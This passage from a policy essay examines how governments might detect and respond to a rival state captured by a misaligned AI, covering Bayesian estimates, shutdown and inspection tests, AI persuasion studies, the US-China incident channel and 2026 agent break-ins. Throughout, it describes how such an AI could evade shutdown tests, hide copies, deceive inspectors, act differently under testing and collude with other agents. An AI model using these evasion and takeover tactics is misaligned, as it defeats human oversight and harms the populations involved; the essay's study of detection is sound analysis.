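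Perroots faced this choice in 1983. He recommended watching the Soviet units closely without raising American readiness, which required almost nothing and gave Moscow no new reason for alarm. The advisory board thought the officers in charge had decided correctly, but by instinct, because they had no guidance on what the Soviet behaviour might mean.

### Deciding without an agreed prior

All these calculations need a starting probability, or prior, and critics can fairly question the 1 in 1,000 because there are no confirmed cases to count. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in n trials, its rate is probably below 3/n. If the world's roughly 190 states had gone three years without a capture, the rate would probably be below about 0.5% per state per year. But this estimate relies on two unsafe assumptions, that someone would have noticed a capture and that future AI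 systems will be no more capable than those of the past three years.

The likelihood ratios are guesses for the same reason. A result such as 5.7% could therefore look more precise than it is, and an official who already wanted to act could choose a prior that justified acting.

Defenders of the method can reply that analysts do not have to agree on one prior, because they can try a range of priors and see whether the decision changes.

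| Prior | Signs independent | Two signs share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With a 2% threshold, someone with a prior of 1 in 100 would act whether or not the signs are linked, and someone with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would wait either way. The link changes the decision only for people with priors between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 560. If most of a government's advisers fall in that range, the service should find out whether a secret war cabinet exists before it spends money on anything else.

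Analysts can also work backwards from the 2% threshold. An analyst who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 20 to reach it. The ratio needed is only about 2 for a starting probability of 1 in 100, and about 200 for 1 in 10,000. Analysts who disagree about the probability of AI control may still agree on whether a particular discovery would be 20 times as likely with AI control as without it.

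This reply only partly works. A range of priors cannot settle a decision when reasonable people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acting, and they may also disagree about how much harm each choice could do. But they may agree more about the mildest and most drastic steps. Five of the six results in the table are high enough to justify collecting more intelligence, one is high enough to justify sabotage, and none is high enough to justify war.

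## Testing the rival government directly

A foreign government that is still unsure after weighing the signs could ask the rival state to prove that humans govern it. This would help only if the proof were harder for an AI-controlled state to give than for a human-led one.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided what states learn about each other into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, that a liar can make as easily as an honest government. An index is behaviour that a state would struggle to fake because it is so closely tied to what the state is or can do. A general who claims that his army can cross a river sends a signal, while the crossing itself is an index. Jervis also warned that deceivers can learn which indices observers trust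 and try to manipulate those indices.

An AI that can write and speak like any official can send any signal the state could send, including letters, phone calls and video conferences. A foreign government should therefore ask for indices, preferably ones that the AI's skill with words and images would not help it fake.

James Fearon, another political scientist, explained in 1997 that governments can make their signals credible by making them costly. A government can sink costs by spending money it cannot recover, for example to move an army. It can also tie its hands by making a public promise that it would lose support at home for breaking. Gorbachev's troop cuts were also a costly signal.

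Suppose that a state gains B if foreigners believe humans govern it. Giving a particular proof would cost a human government H and a misaligned AI A. The proof tells the two apart when:

H < B < A

A human government would then gain by giving the proof, and an AI would lose by it.

Many signals that work between human governments would not reveal whether an AI is in control. An AI in control of a rich economy could spend as much money on a signal as a human government could. Public promises would not constrain it much either, because it might control the news and the police, and its figurehead would take any blame. The best tests would require the government to give people the power to correct its AI systems or switch them off, because an AI in control would lose a great deal by doing so and a human government might lose little.

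Even messages that are easy to send sometimes carry information. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that a threat can damage relations well beyond the dispute at hand, so a state that cares little about the dispute has reason not to bluff. That reasoning does not help much here, because human-led and AI-controlled governments would both say that humans were in charge, and an AI-controlled one would risk far more by admitting the truth.

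### Meeting the leader alone

To be a useful test, an in-person meeting would have to last several hours and take place somewhere neither government controlled. Both leaders would leave their aides, phones and earpieces outside and use human interpreters.

Ordinary summits are very different. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the frequency historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November lasted an hour. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Trump.

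Even a long private conversation would consist mostly of signals. The visitor could get an index by agreeing with the leader on an action that nobody had prepared, such as pulling a particular battalion back from the border within two days. The leader would write the order by hand and send it by courier, and the visitor's government would check by satellite whether the battalion moved.

The leader of a human-led state might grumble or insist on asking the defence minister, but could get the order carried out. In an AI-controlled state, the AI might cancel the meeting on security grounds, give the figurehead a hidden earpiece, or threaten the figurehead's family beforehand. It might also let the order go through, because one battalion matters little. An order to disconnect an AI system from an army headquarters would be a harder test.

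A leader who isn't under AI control could also refuse to meet in person for fear of assassination, as Iranian officials say of Khamenei. Governments also worry about what their leaders might concede without advisers. After Trump met Vladimir Putin in Helsinki in 2018 with only interpreters present, Democrats in Congress wanted to question Trump's interpreter because they were concerned about what Trump might have agreed to.

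### Interviewing officials separately

Investigators could also ask to speak privately with a general, a treasury official, a diplomat and an engineer who maintains the government's AI. They would question each of them about the same recent decision before the officials could compare notes. They could ask who first proposed the decision, who objected, and what changed as a result. They could also ask when each official last rejected an AI recommendation and what happened next.

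If investigators asked officials in a human-led state who had made a decision, the officials would probably disagree about details and exaggerate their own importance, but their accounts should identify the same person or group. In an AI-controlled state, the accounts might match too closely because the AI had rehearsed the witnesses, or they might not identify anyone. An AI could also choose which officials the investigators met, so the investigators should choose whom to interview and include some recently retired officials.

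More witnesses help only if they have different sources of information. Suppose each official has a 30% chance of having noticed something wrong and being willing to mention it. With five independent witnesses, the chance that at least one would speak up is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five rely on the same AI briefings, that chance might be little better than 30%.

Almost any state would have grounds to refuse private interviews between its senior officials and a rival's investigators. Such meetings are an excellent opportunity to recruit spies, and an official who answered frankly might break secrecy laws. A closed dictatorship would probably refuse even if its dictator were firmly in charge. It might agree to interviews about a civilian matter, such as how it set this year's budget, and these would still show whether a person had made the main choices.

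### Inspecting who can halt AI systems

An inspection could come closer to the reversal test by examining how people would stop the AI systems in the armed forces and the main ministries. For each system, inspectors would ask who may order a halt, how the order reaches the machines, and whether it passes through any AI. They would then ask the operators to carry out a shutdown drill. Trained staff who can cut the power by hand are an index of human control, which is stronger evidence than a signal such as a regulation that gives a minister the right to do so.

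A human-led state should be able to produce several people who know the procedure and have practised it, but it might also have neglected to prepare. Inspectors who found an untrained operator and a missing key would learn that the government was careless and perhaps easy to capture.

An AI-controlled state could show inspectors working switches for halting the AI, at little risk to it, if the AI had copies elsewhere or if the people with the keys would never hear of a reason to use them. Inspectors would need to test whether an operator could receive a halt order that the AI did not want delivered, for example from a minister who walked into the building.

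The strongest innocent reason for refusing is military. A rival with a list of the people and cables that can disable a country's air defences would know whom to bribe and what to bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem through managed access, under which a state can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check for banned activity. Inspectors from neutral countries could work under similar limits and report only whether a working halt procedure existed, but hiding details from them would also make it easier for an AI to deceive them.

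### A witnessed shutdown

In the most demanding test, the state would switch off its main military and government AI systems for a few days in front of foreign witnesses. Inspectors at the data centres would check that electricity use had fallen, and others would watch ministries work without the systems.

A human-led government would be slower during the shutdown and might make embarrassing mistakes, but it could still make decisions. The witnesses could test this by proposing something unexpected, such as a prisoner exchange, and seeing who answered. They should then check whether the decision held once the machines were back on. If ministers agreed to the exchange and the state abandoned it soon after the restart, the witnesses would have reason for suspicion.

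A misaligned AI might accept a short shutdown if it was confident that someone would restart it unchanged. The AI's loss, A in the condition above, would then be small, and the test would reveal little. The officials should therefore be free to change the AI's instructions, install a different model or leave the old one off, and they should decide without its advice. Even then, an AI could run a copy in a hidden data centre, or leave instructions with its staff for every likely event.

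Governments that are not under AI control would have good reasons to refuse this too. Switching off air defences for three days could invite an attack, and if hospitals and payments depended on AI, people might die and businesses might go bankrupt. A government could reduce the danger by shutting down one sector at a time, but an AI might use the systems still running to protect itself.

### What a refusal would mean

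Because honest governments would often refuse such tests, a refusal would usually be weak evidence. Suppose 90% of AI-controlled states and 60% of human-led ones would refuse a shutdown. A refusal would then multiply the odds of AI control by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and acceptance would cut them to a quarter (0.1/0.4).

The government asking for the test can make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. As an illustration, if it offered to shut down its own systems at the same time, and this reduced refusals among human-led states to 20%, a refusal would multiply the odds of AI control by 4.5 and an acceptance would cut them to an eighth. This suggests that a government should offer to take any test it demands of others, though its own generals might object as strongly as the rival's.

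### A sincere leader whom an AI has persuaded

None of the four tests would reliably detect AI control if the leader freely and sincerely believed what a misaligned AI had told her. She would easily pass the private meeting, and she might switch the AI off for a weekend and then turn it back on because she valued its advice.

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from a June 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

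The human persuaders received cash incentives, and some trained for hours. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows the average change in attitude, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | How much more the AI produced |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
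| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at spotting inaccurate ones.

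In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for professional canvassers.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

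This is very different from persuading a head of state. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger, usually for about 14 minutes, and had little at stake. A president has public positions to defend, colleagues who disagree and a career that depends on the outcome. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk a leader into a war or into giving up command of an army.

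On the other hand, an AI adviser could talk to a leader every day for years and choose which facts she saw. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. The adviser would also know her well, but it is unclear how much this would help it persuade her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference.

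The visitor could try to change the leader's mind about one fact, because she would still pass the reversal test if the state followed her when she changed her mind. For example, if her AI had told her that a neighbour was massing troops, the visitor could suggest that she send an old friend to look. If the friend found no troops, and the army obeyed when she cancelled a mobilisation against the AI's advice, that would be good evidence of human rule.

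A failed attempt to convince a leader would show much less, because leaders have good reason to distrust evidence from a rival, especially when AI can forge photographs and documents. She might also be convinced in the afternoon and return to her old opinion after an evening with her AI, but honest human advisers talk leaders out of things too. Shutting down the AI would at least make her decide without it for a while. The persuasion study does not show how quickly opinions drift back in the first days, so a weekend shutdown might be too short.

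### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Governments have not agreed to anything as intrusive as these tests. The nearest official arrangement is a channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments took three years to agree on it.

After high-level talks in California in 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A government that reacted this way to a discussion would probably react worse to a request to switch off its military computers, whether humans or an AI controlled the government.

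In November 2024, in Peru, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the agreement described by the Los Angeles Times, which was to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement did not forbid AI systems that interpret warnings of an attack or advise a president on how to respond, so a leader under rule by advice could honour it completely.

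The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

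On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in more general terms that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The promise about military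 operations therefore rests on Bessent's account.

Such a channel could help settle whether a government had ordered a particular attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. He thought both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably dedicated technical staff.

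Suppose that an AI agent on American servers began disrupting a Chinese port. Washington could tell Beijing that the agent had escaped from a company and that engineers would stop it within the hour. The message alone would be only a claim, but if the disruption stopped on time, Beijing would have evidence that someone or something on the American side could halt the agent. Beijing might then decide not to retaliate, but it still would not know whether humans or an AI governed the United States.

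Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Neither category covers a government that has come under an AI's control. In that case, the officials answering the calls would depend on the AI for information or be working for it.

A captured government could use the channel to deceive other governments. It could report small incidents promptly and truthfully, hand over technical records, and shut down a minor agent whenever the other side complained. After a few years of this, foreign officials might trust its word on larger matters. It could also blame its own attacks on agents that it claimed had escaped. It could easily keep its promise to involve a human in military operations, since a general could sign every order after reading only the AI's summary.

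Foreign governments' questions would also help the AI hide. If Washington asked about an unexplained rise in electricity use at one site, an AI governing China would learn that American intelligence was watching the site and could move its work elsewhere. A government that suspected AI control should therefore keep its best evidence out of the channel and ask questions whose answers it can check independently.

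## Whether recognition would come in time to organize resistance

Interviews, inspections and shutdown tests all take time, and an AI that had captured a state could use that time to make itself harder to remove. Foreign governments would have to notice that something was wrong, confirm that an AI was responsible, persuade other governments and organise resistance. They would have to finish before consolidation, the point after which outsiders could no longer dislodge the AI. Recognition comes in time if:

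time to notice + time to confirm + time to persuade + time to organise < time to consolidation

The time available for resistance starts when capture begins. The time needed to organize it includes the wait for measures to work, because trade sanctions that start a week before consolidation would achieve very little.

### A fast, a middle and a slow case

The durations in this table are illustrative and in months.

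| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Confirm | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Persuade | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Organise | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 8 | 22 | 126 |
| Time to consolidation | 3 | 24 | 120 |
| Latest month to notice | Too late from the start | 8 | 54 |

In the fast case, better spying alone would not help. Even if a foreign service noticed and confirmed the capture on the day it began, governments would still need five months to agree and organise, but the AI would need only three to consolidate its control.

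The middle case succeeds with two months to spare, so a three-month delay in any one of the four stages would miss the deadline. If each stage independently has a one-in-five chance of such a delay, the chance of meeting the deadline is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

In this example, a slow capture gives foreign governments ten years to recognize it and organize resistance, and they finish six months too late. They take five years to notice because the changes in any single year are too small to look alarming, and other countries get used to trading with the state. If a yearly review of the evidence cut that time to three years, they would finish 18 months early.

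### How long noticing and confirming took in 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 give real figures for noticing and confirming. None involved the capture of a government.

In June an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct who knew what.

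| Date | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
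| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |

The agent got in when it was still 18 June in the United States, 84 days before the Australian date of the email. OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the incident and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public.

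OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got into the company's systems on 11 July, although Fortune (2026), following Hugging Face, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its own agents. OpenAI connected them to the attack the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

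Nine days from entry to identification is quick, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and using the internet in ways they were not supposed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, the people leading it did not know how significant the May observations were. About eight weeks after those first observations, OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

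Anthropic took longer to discover that its models had broken into three organisations. It found the break-ins in July, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs, and the earliest dated from April, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

Noticing was the longest stage in the Medicare case, taking up to 54 of the 92 days. It might have taken far longer without the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI found the Medicare entry in a review it started after that attack. A foreign service that already suspected a particular state would have an advantage because it would know where to look.

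### Why a captured government would be harder to read

OpenAI and Anthropic owned the agents, kept records of the agents' actions, and eventually told the victims. A captured government would not keep such records for foreigners or warn them, and its officials might not know there was anything to report.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long it can take to confirm what a state is hiding, though it is only an analogy because humans ran it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it secretly built a large programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British inspectors first visited the sites 15 months later, in January 1991, and their hosts obstructed them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

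Pasechnik could reveal the secret because he had helped to keep it. If an AI ruled by giving advice, there might be no one who had knowingly helped to keep its secret, so the six months that the middle case allows for confirmation may be optimistic. American agencies also took years to accept Gorbachev's changes, and they have spent nine months arguing about who decides in Iran.

### Persuading other governments and organising them

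Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United Nations Security Council condemned the invasion that day and imposed sanctions four days later. American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia within about a week. On 29 November the Council authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January, and a coalition of more than 30 countries began bombing on 17 January 1991.

The Gulf War started 168 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, even though the invasion was obvious. Iraqi tanks were in Kuwait City, the Kuwaiti government was asking for help, and Iraq had announced that it was annexing the country. Conditions for organising a response were also unusually good, because the Soviet Union was cooperating with the United States, much of the world's oil was at risk, and Saudi Arabia offered bases next to the battlefield. Five and a half months is therefore closer to the minimum time for organising a large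 war than to the typical time, although governments imposed sanctions much sooner.

A hidden threat is harder to agree on. The League of Nations took 17 months to reach a verdict on Manchuria, even though it could send investigators there. In late 2021 the United States told its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. It shared intelligence for about three months, and satellite pictures showed the Russian army at the border. French and German officials still doubted that Vladimir Putin would attack, and many changed their minds only when he did, on 24 February 2022. Part of the difficulty was that the allies disagreed about Russia's intentions, even though they agreed about the troops. Evidence of AI control would mostly concern intentions.

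History offers limited reassurance that states will combine against a power that threatens to dominate them, although balance-of-power theory predicts that they will. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little et al., 2007) checked this prediction against eight studies of international systems covering more than 2,000 years, most of them outside modern Europe. It found no general tendency towards balance, and one power often came to dominate. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another, finishing in 221 BC.

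Wohlforth and colleagues give several reasons for such failures. Each threatened state would prefer the others to do the fighting. States also find it hard to copy the methods that made the rising power strong, and they are often unsure which power is the most dangerous until late. AI control would make this uncertainty much worse, because governments would have to agree on who ruled the rival as well as on how strong it was. But the evidence comes from periods when rulers communicated by messenger, and modern governments can compare intelligence within hours.

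In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that a threatened state is more likely to respond too weakly or too late when its leaders disagree about the danger, when they are divided among themselves, when its society is divided, or when the government fears losing power if it asks for sacrifices. He used this to explain why Britain and France responded slowly to Germany in the 1930s. Both countries could see that Germany was rearming, but many of their politicians disagreed about what Hitler wanted.

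An AI that understood this could keep its rivals divided without deceiving them about anything important. It could sell one country cheap medicines, settle an old border dispute with another, and invest in the home region of a third country's finance minister. Even honest, capable officials in those governments would then have a reason to doubt the evidence, and a coalition against a state that had become easier to deal with would seem odd to them.

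### How quickly an AI could consolidate

Researchers disagree widely about how fast very capable AI would arrive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished a fast rise over days or less, a moderate one over months or years, and a slow one over decades. He thought an explosive rise more likely than a slow one, because an AI that could improve itself might speed up its own development. *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argued for a more gradual rise. He expected somewhat weaker systems to transform the economy first, so that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

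The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems influence the economy, society and government decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar decline in human influence, driven by competition between companies and between states. If these accounts are right, other governments would have years of evidence. But they would be undergoing the same changes, and might see nothing strange in another state whose ministers no longer questioned their AI systems.

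Whether recognition would come in time depends only partly on how fast an AI becomes capable. An AI that could outthink every official in a country would still depend on human technicians, power-station crews and soldiers until it had built enough machines to replace them, which would take time. This is why the AI in *AI 2027* waits about two and a half years after the last plausible chance to switch it off before it attacks openly. But political change can be faster than technical change. A coup can put a new ruler in charge of an army overnight, and an AI that already ran the army's communications might take control just as quickly.

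The deadline also depends on which state the AI captures. No government wants to invade a country with hundreds of nuclear missiles. If an AI gained control of such an arsenal, military resistance from abroad might become impossible on the same day, even if the AI still needed foreign chips and human workers. An AI that captured a small state might never consolidate control on its own if the state imported its electricity and rented its computing from a foreign company, since neighbours could cut off both.

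For a nuclear-armed state, recognition is useful mostly before the AI has full control, while people inside can still reverse the AI's decisions. Foreign governments could help those people by giving them accurate information about what the AI is doing. One government could do this alone, within days of becoming suspicious.

### Whether other states' AI systems would help

By the time an AI could capture a government, other governments would probably be using similar systems to analyse intelligence, which could save a great deal of time. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI defences to detect the agent in its network, and OpenAI's later review covered billions of agent runs, far more than people could read. An intelligence service could likewise use AI to compare 20 years of a rival's budgets, laws and troop movements. Its allies could run the same evidence through their own systems,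 which might persuade them sooner than a briefing from the accuser would.

But an AI adviser could also mislead the government it served. If the two states used models from the same developer, the adviser might share the goals of the AI it was supposed to expose. The two systems might also make a deal, as they do in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. There is some evidence that real AI agents can join forces unexpectedly. OpenAI found that agents with separate tasks cooperated without permission during the July attack and sometimes adopted one another's goals.

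A misaligned adviser might raise a false alarm as well as hide a real capture. If it persuaded its government that an AI controlled a rival still led by humans, it could win a larger military budget and more authority for itself.

As a precaution, analysts could test the adviser on invented cases. If they wrote files on 20 imaginary states, ten of them controlled by an AI, and the adviser flagged nine of those ten and one of the others, its warnings would seem to have a likelihood ratio of about 9. The real figure would be less certain, because the invented captures would contain only signs that people had thought of, and a misaligned adviser might recognise the test and answer honestly until a real case came along. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that models may behave differently in tests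 than in real use.

Governments could reduce the risk by consulting systems from different developers, including systems built before the suspected capture, and by having people check the few facts the conclusion depends on. If three allies consulted the same company's model, their agreement would be little more evidence than a single answer.

### Agreed warning levels

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what they would treat as a warning. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps that would precede an attack, such as the movement of troops and equipment, and watched for them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, this kind of system lets officials prepare scripted responses before a crisis. In February 2026 the institute proposed a scale for AI loss of control:

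| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, at least three kinds of warning behaviour in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
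| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and the harm is large and hard to contain |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* explains that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene before the risk grows.

On 6 August 2026, the institute rated the Hugging Face attack, the Anthropic break-ins and an incident during British government testing at level 2 on the scale. Its own analysis of the British incident found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Three such kinds of warning behaviour occurring together are one of the signs of level 4. Level 2 is defensible if a case must show all the signs of level 4 to be rated there, because the British testers reported no resulting harm. But two governments using the same scale could easily have reached different ratings, and they would then have spent the time available to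 respond arguing about the level.

The scale also describes AI systems in general, so allies would need a separate one for a state suspected of being under AI control. They could agree, for instance, to start a joint review within a week if a rival abolished every post with the power to halt its military AI.

If the levels are published, a misaligned AI could read them and keep its behaviour just below the threshold for the next one, or fake the signs of a higher level in another country to turn suspicion on its rivals. Allies could keep some of their criteria secret, but that would make the system harder for anyone else to trust.

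### Emergency planning

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that governments had no common way to analyse loss of control and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, regular exercises, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and better coordination between countries.

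The Medicare case gives a rough idea of how much time some of these measures would save. Mandatory reporting and a proper channel to the government could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email, and most of the nine days before the prime minister's office then found out, for a total of up to 38 of the 92 days. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident would have required better monitoring.

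Some governments have begun to prepare for AI incidents. China classes AI security incidents with natural disasters and other national emergencies, and one of its standards committees issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025 (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that the AI Action Plan was a good foundation for spotting risks and handling incidents, but left gaps and did not settle who had the authority to act. After the Medicare incident, Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents.

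Exercises can show where a plan would stall. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two in 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players played the American president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. Governments could adapt such an exercise to a suspected AI takeover of a rival state by giving each player different and partly false information about who ruled it, and recording how long the players took to agree.

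Most of this planning concerns accidents that the responding government itself would want to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that little research deals with what to do once an AI is beyond human control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the new channel between the United States and China would probably cover incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shut a hospital. A well-hidden capture of a state might cause no such harm until it was too late to organize resistance.

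### Steps that allies agree beforehand

The invasion of Ukraine also shows that preparation can speed a response. While the allies disagreed about whether Russia would attack, American and European officials drafted sanctions in case it did, and they announced the first large packages within days of the invasion. Governments that doubted that Russia would attack could still help write the plan, because they were only promising to act if it did.

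Allies worried about AI capture could do something similar. They could draft an order suspending exports of AI chips, decide who would examine the evidence, and agree what the suspected government would have to show for the exports to resume. They could also appoint a team to argue that humans were still in charge, so that they would not have to wait for a sceptical ally to make that case.

In the fast case from the table, such preparation might cut the time for persuading and organising from five months to one. The total would fall from eight months to four, still a month over the three-month deadline. To meet the deadline, the allies would also have to cut confirmation from two months to less than one, which would mean acting while they were still fairly unsure.

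Making any drastic step automatic would be dangerous. In 1914 the European powers had detailed plans to mobilise their armies quickly, which left their leaders very little time to negotiate once one country had begun. An agreement to consult within 48 hours would save time without this danger, whereas a forged report could start a war if governments had agreed to bomb data centres whenever the evidence reached a certain level.

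### Acting on suspicion

Governments could save time by starting one stage before they finish the previous one. If the allies in the middle case began persuading and organising as soon as they noticed something wrong, while still trying to confirm it, they would be ready after 16 months instead of 22. They could stop if the suspicion proved false. If they waited for proof, they might not get it until the AI no longer needed to hide its control.

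A government that acts as soon as concern is justified, however, will probably be acting against a state that humans still govern, because even a low probability of AI control would justify concern. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented evidence to the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, and American investigators later found no stockpiles. The mistake also made the next warning less credible. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, British members of parliament rejected military action by 285 votes to 272, and many speakers mentioned Iraq.

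An accusation of AI control would be an even more convenient pretext for war than an accusation of hiding weapons, because nobody could easily disprove it. A government that wanted war for other reasons could claim that its enemy's leaders were figureheads and that their offers to negotiate came from a machine. Its allies should be especially suspicious if it refused to say what evidence would change its mind.

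Threats could also cause the AI takeover they were meant to prevent. If a government still under human control feared sabotage, it might hide its data centres, cut the staff who could shut them down, and let AI systems command its air defences because they react faster. Each step would make it easier for AI to take control. Officials who might have listened to a private warning would be less willing to once foreign governments had attacked their country.

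The most dangerous argument for acting early is that the opportunity is about to disappear. German generals reasoned this way in 1914, when they believed that by 1917 Russia's army would be too strong to defeat. A government that thought an AI was months from consolidating control would feel the same pressure, and its estimate of the date would probably be much less reliable than the generals' estimate of Russian railways and troops. An earlier estimated deadline makes waiting look worse, but it does not make it more likely that an AI is in control, or make a strike on a nuclear-armed state less deadly.

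Suspicion can justify modest, reversible steps, such as collecting more intelligence and delaying chip exports. A government could also protect its own networks, brief its allies and warn trusted officials in the rival state, although a warning might reveal what its spies knew. If an AI took control quickly, a responsible government might not have enough evidence in time to justify sabotage or war.
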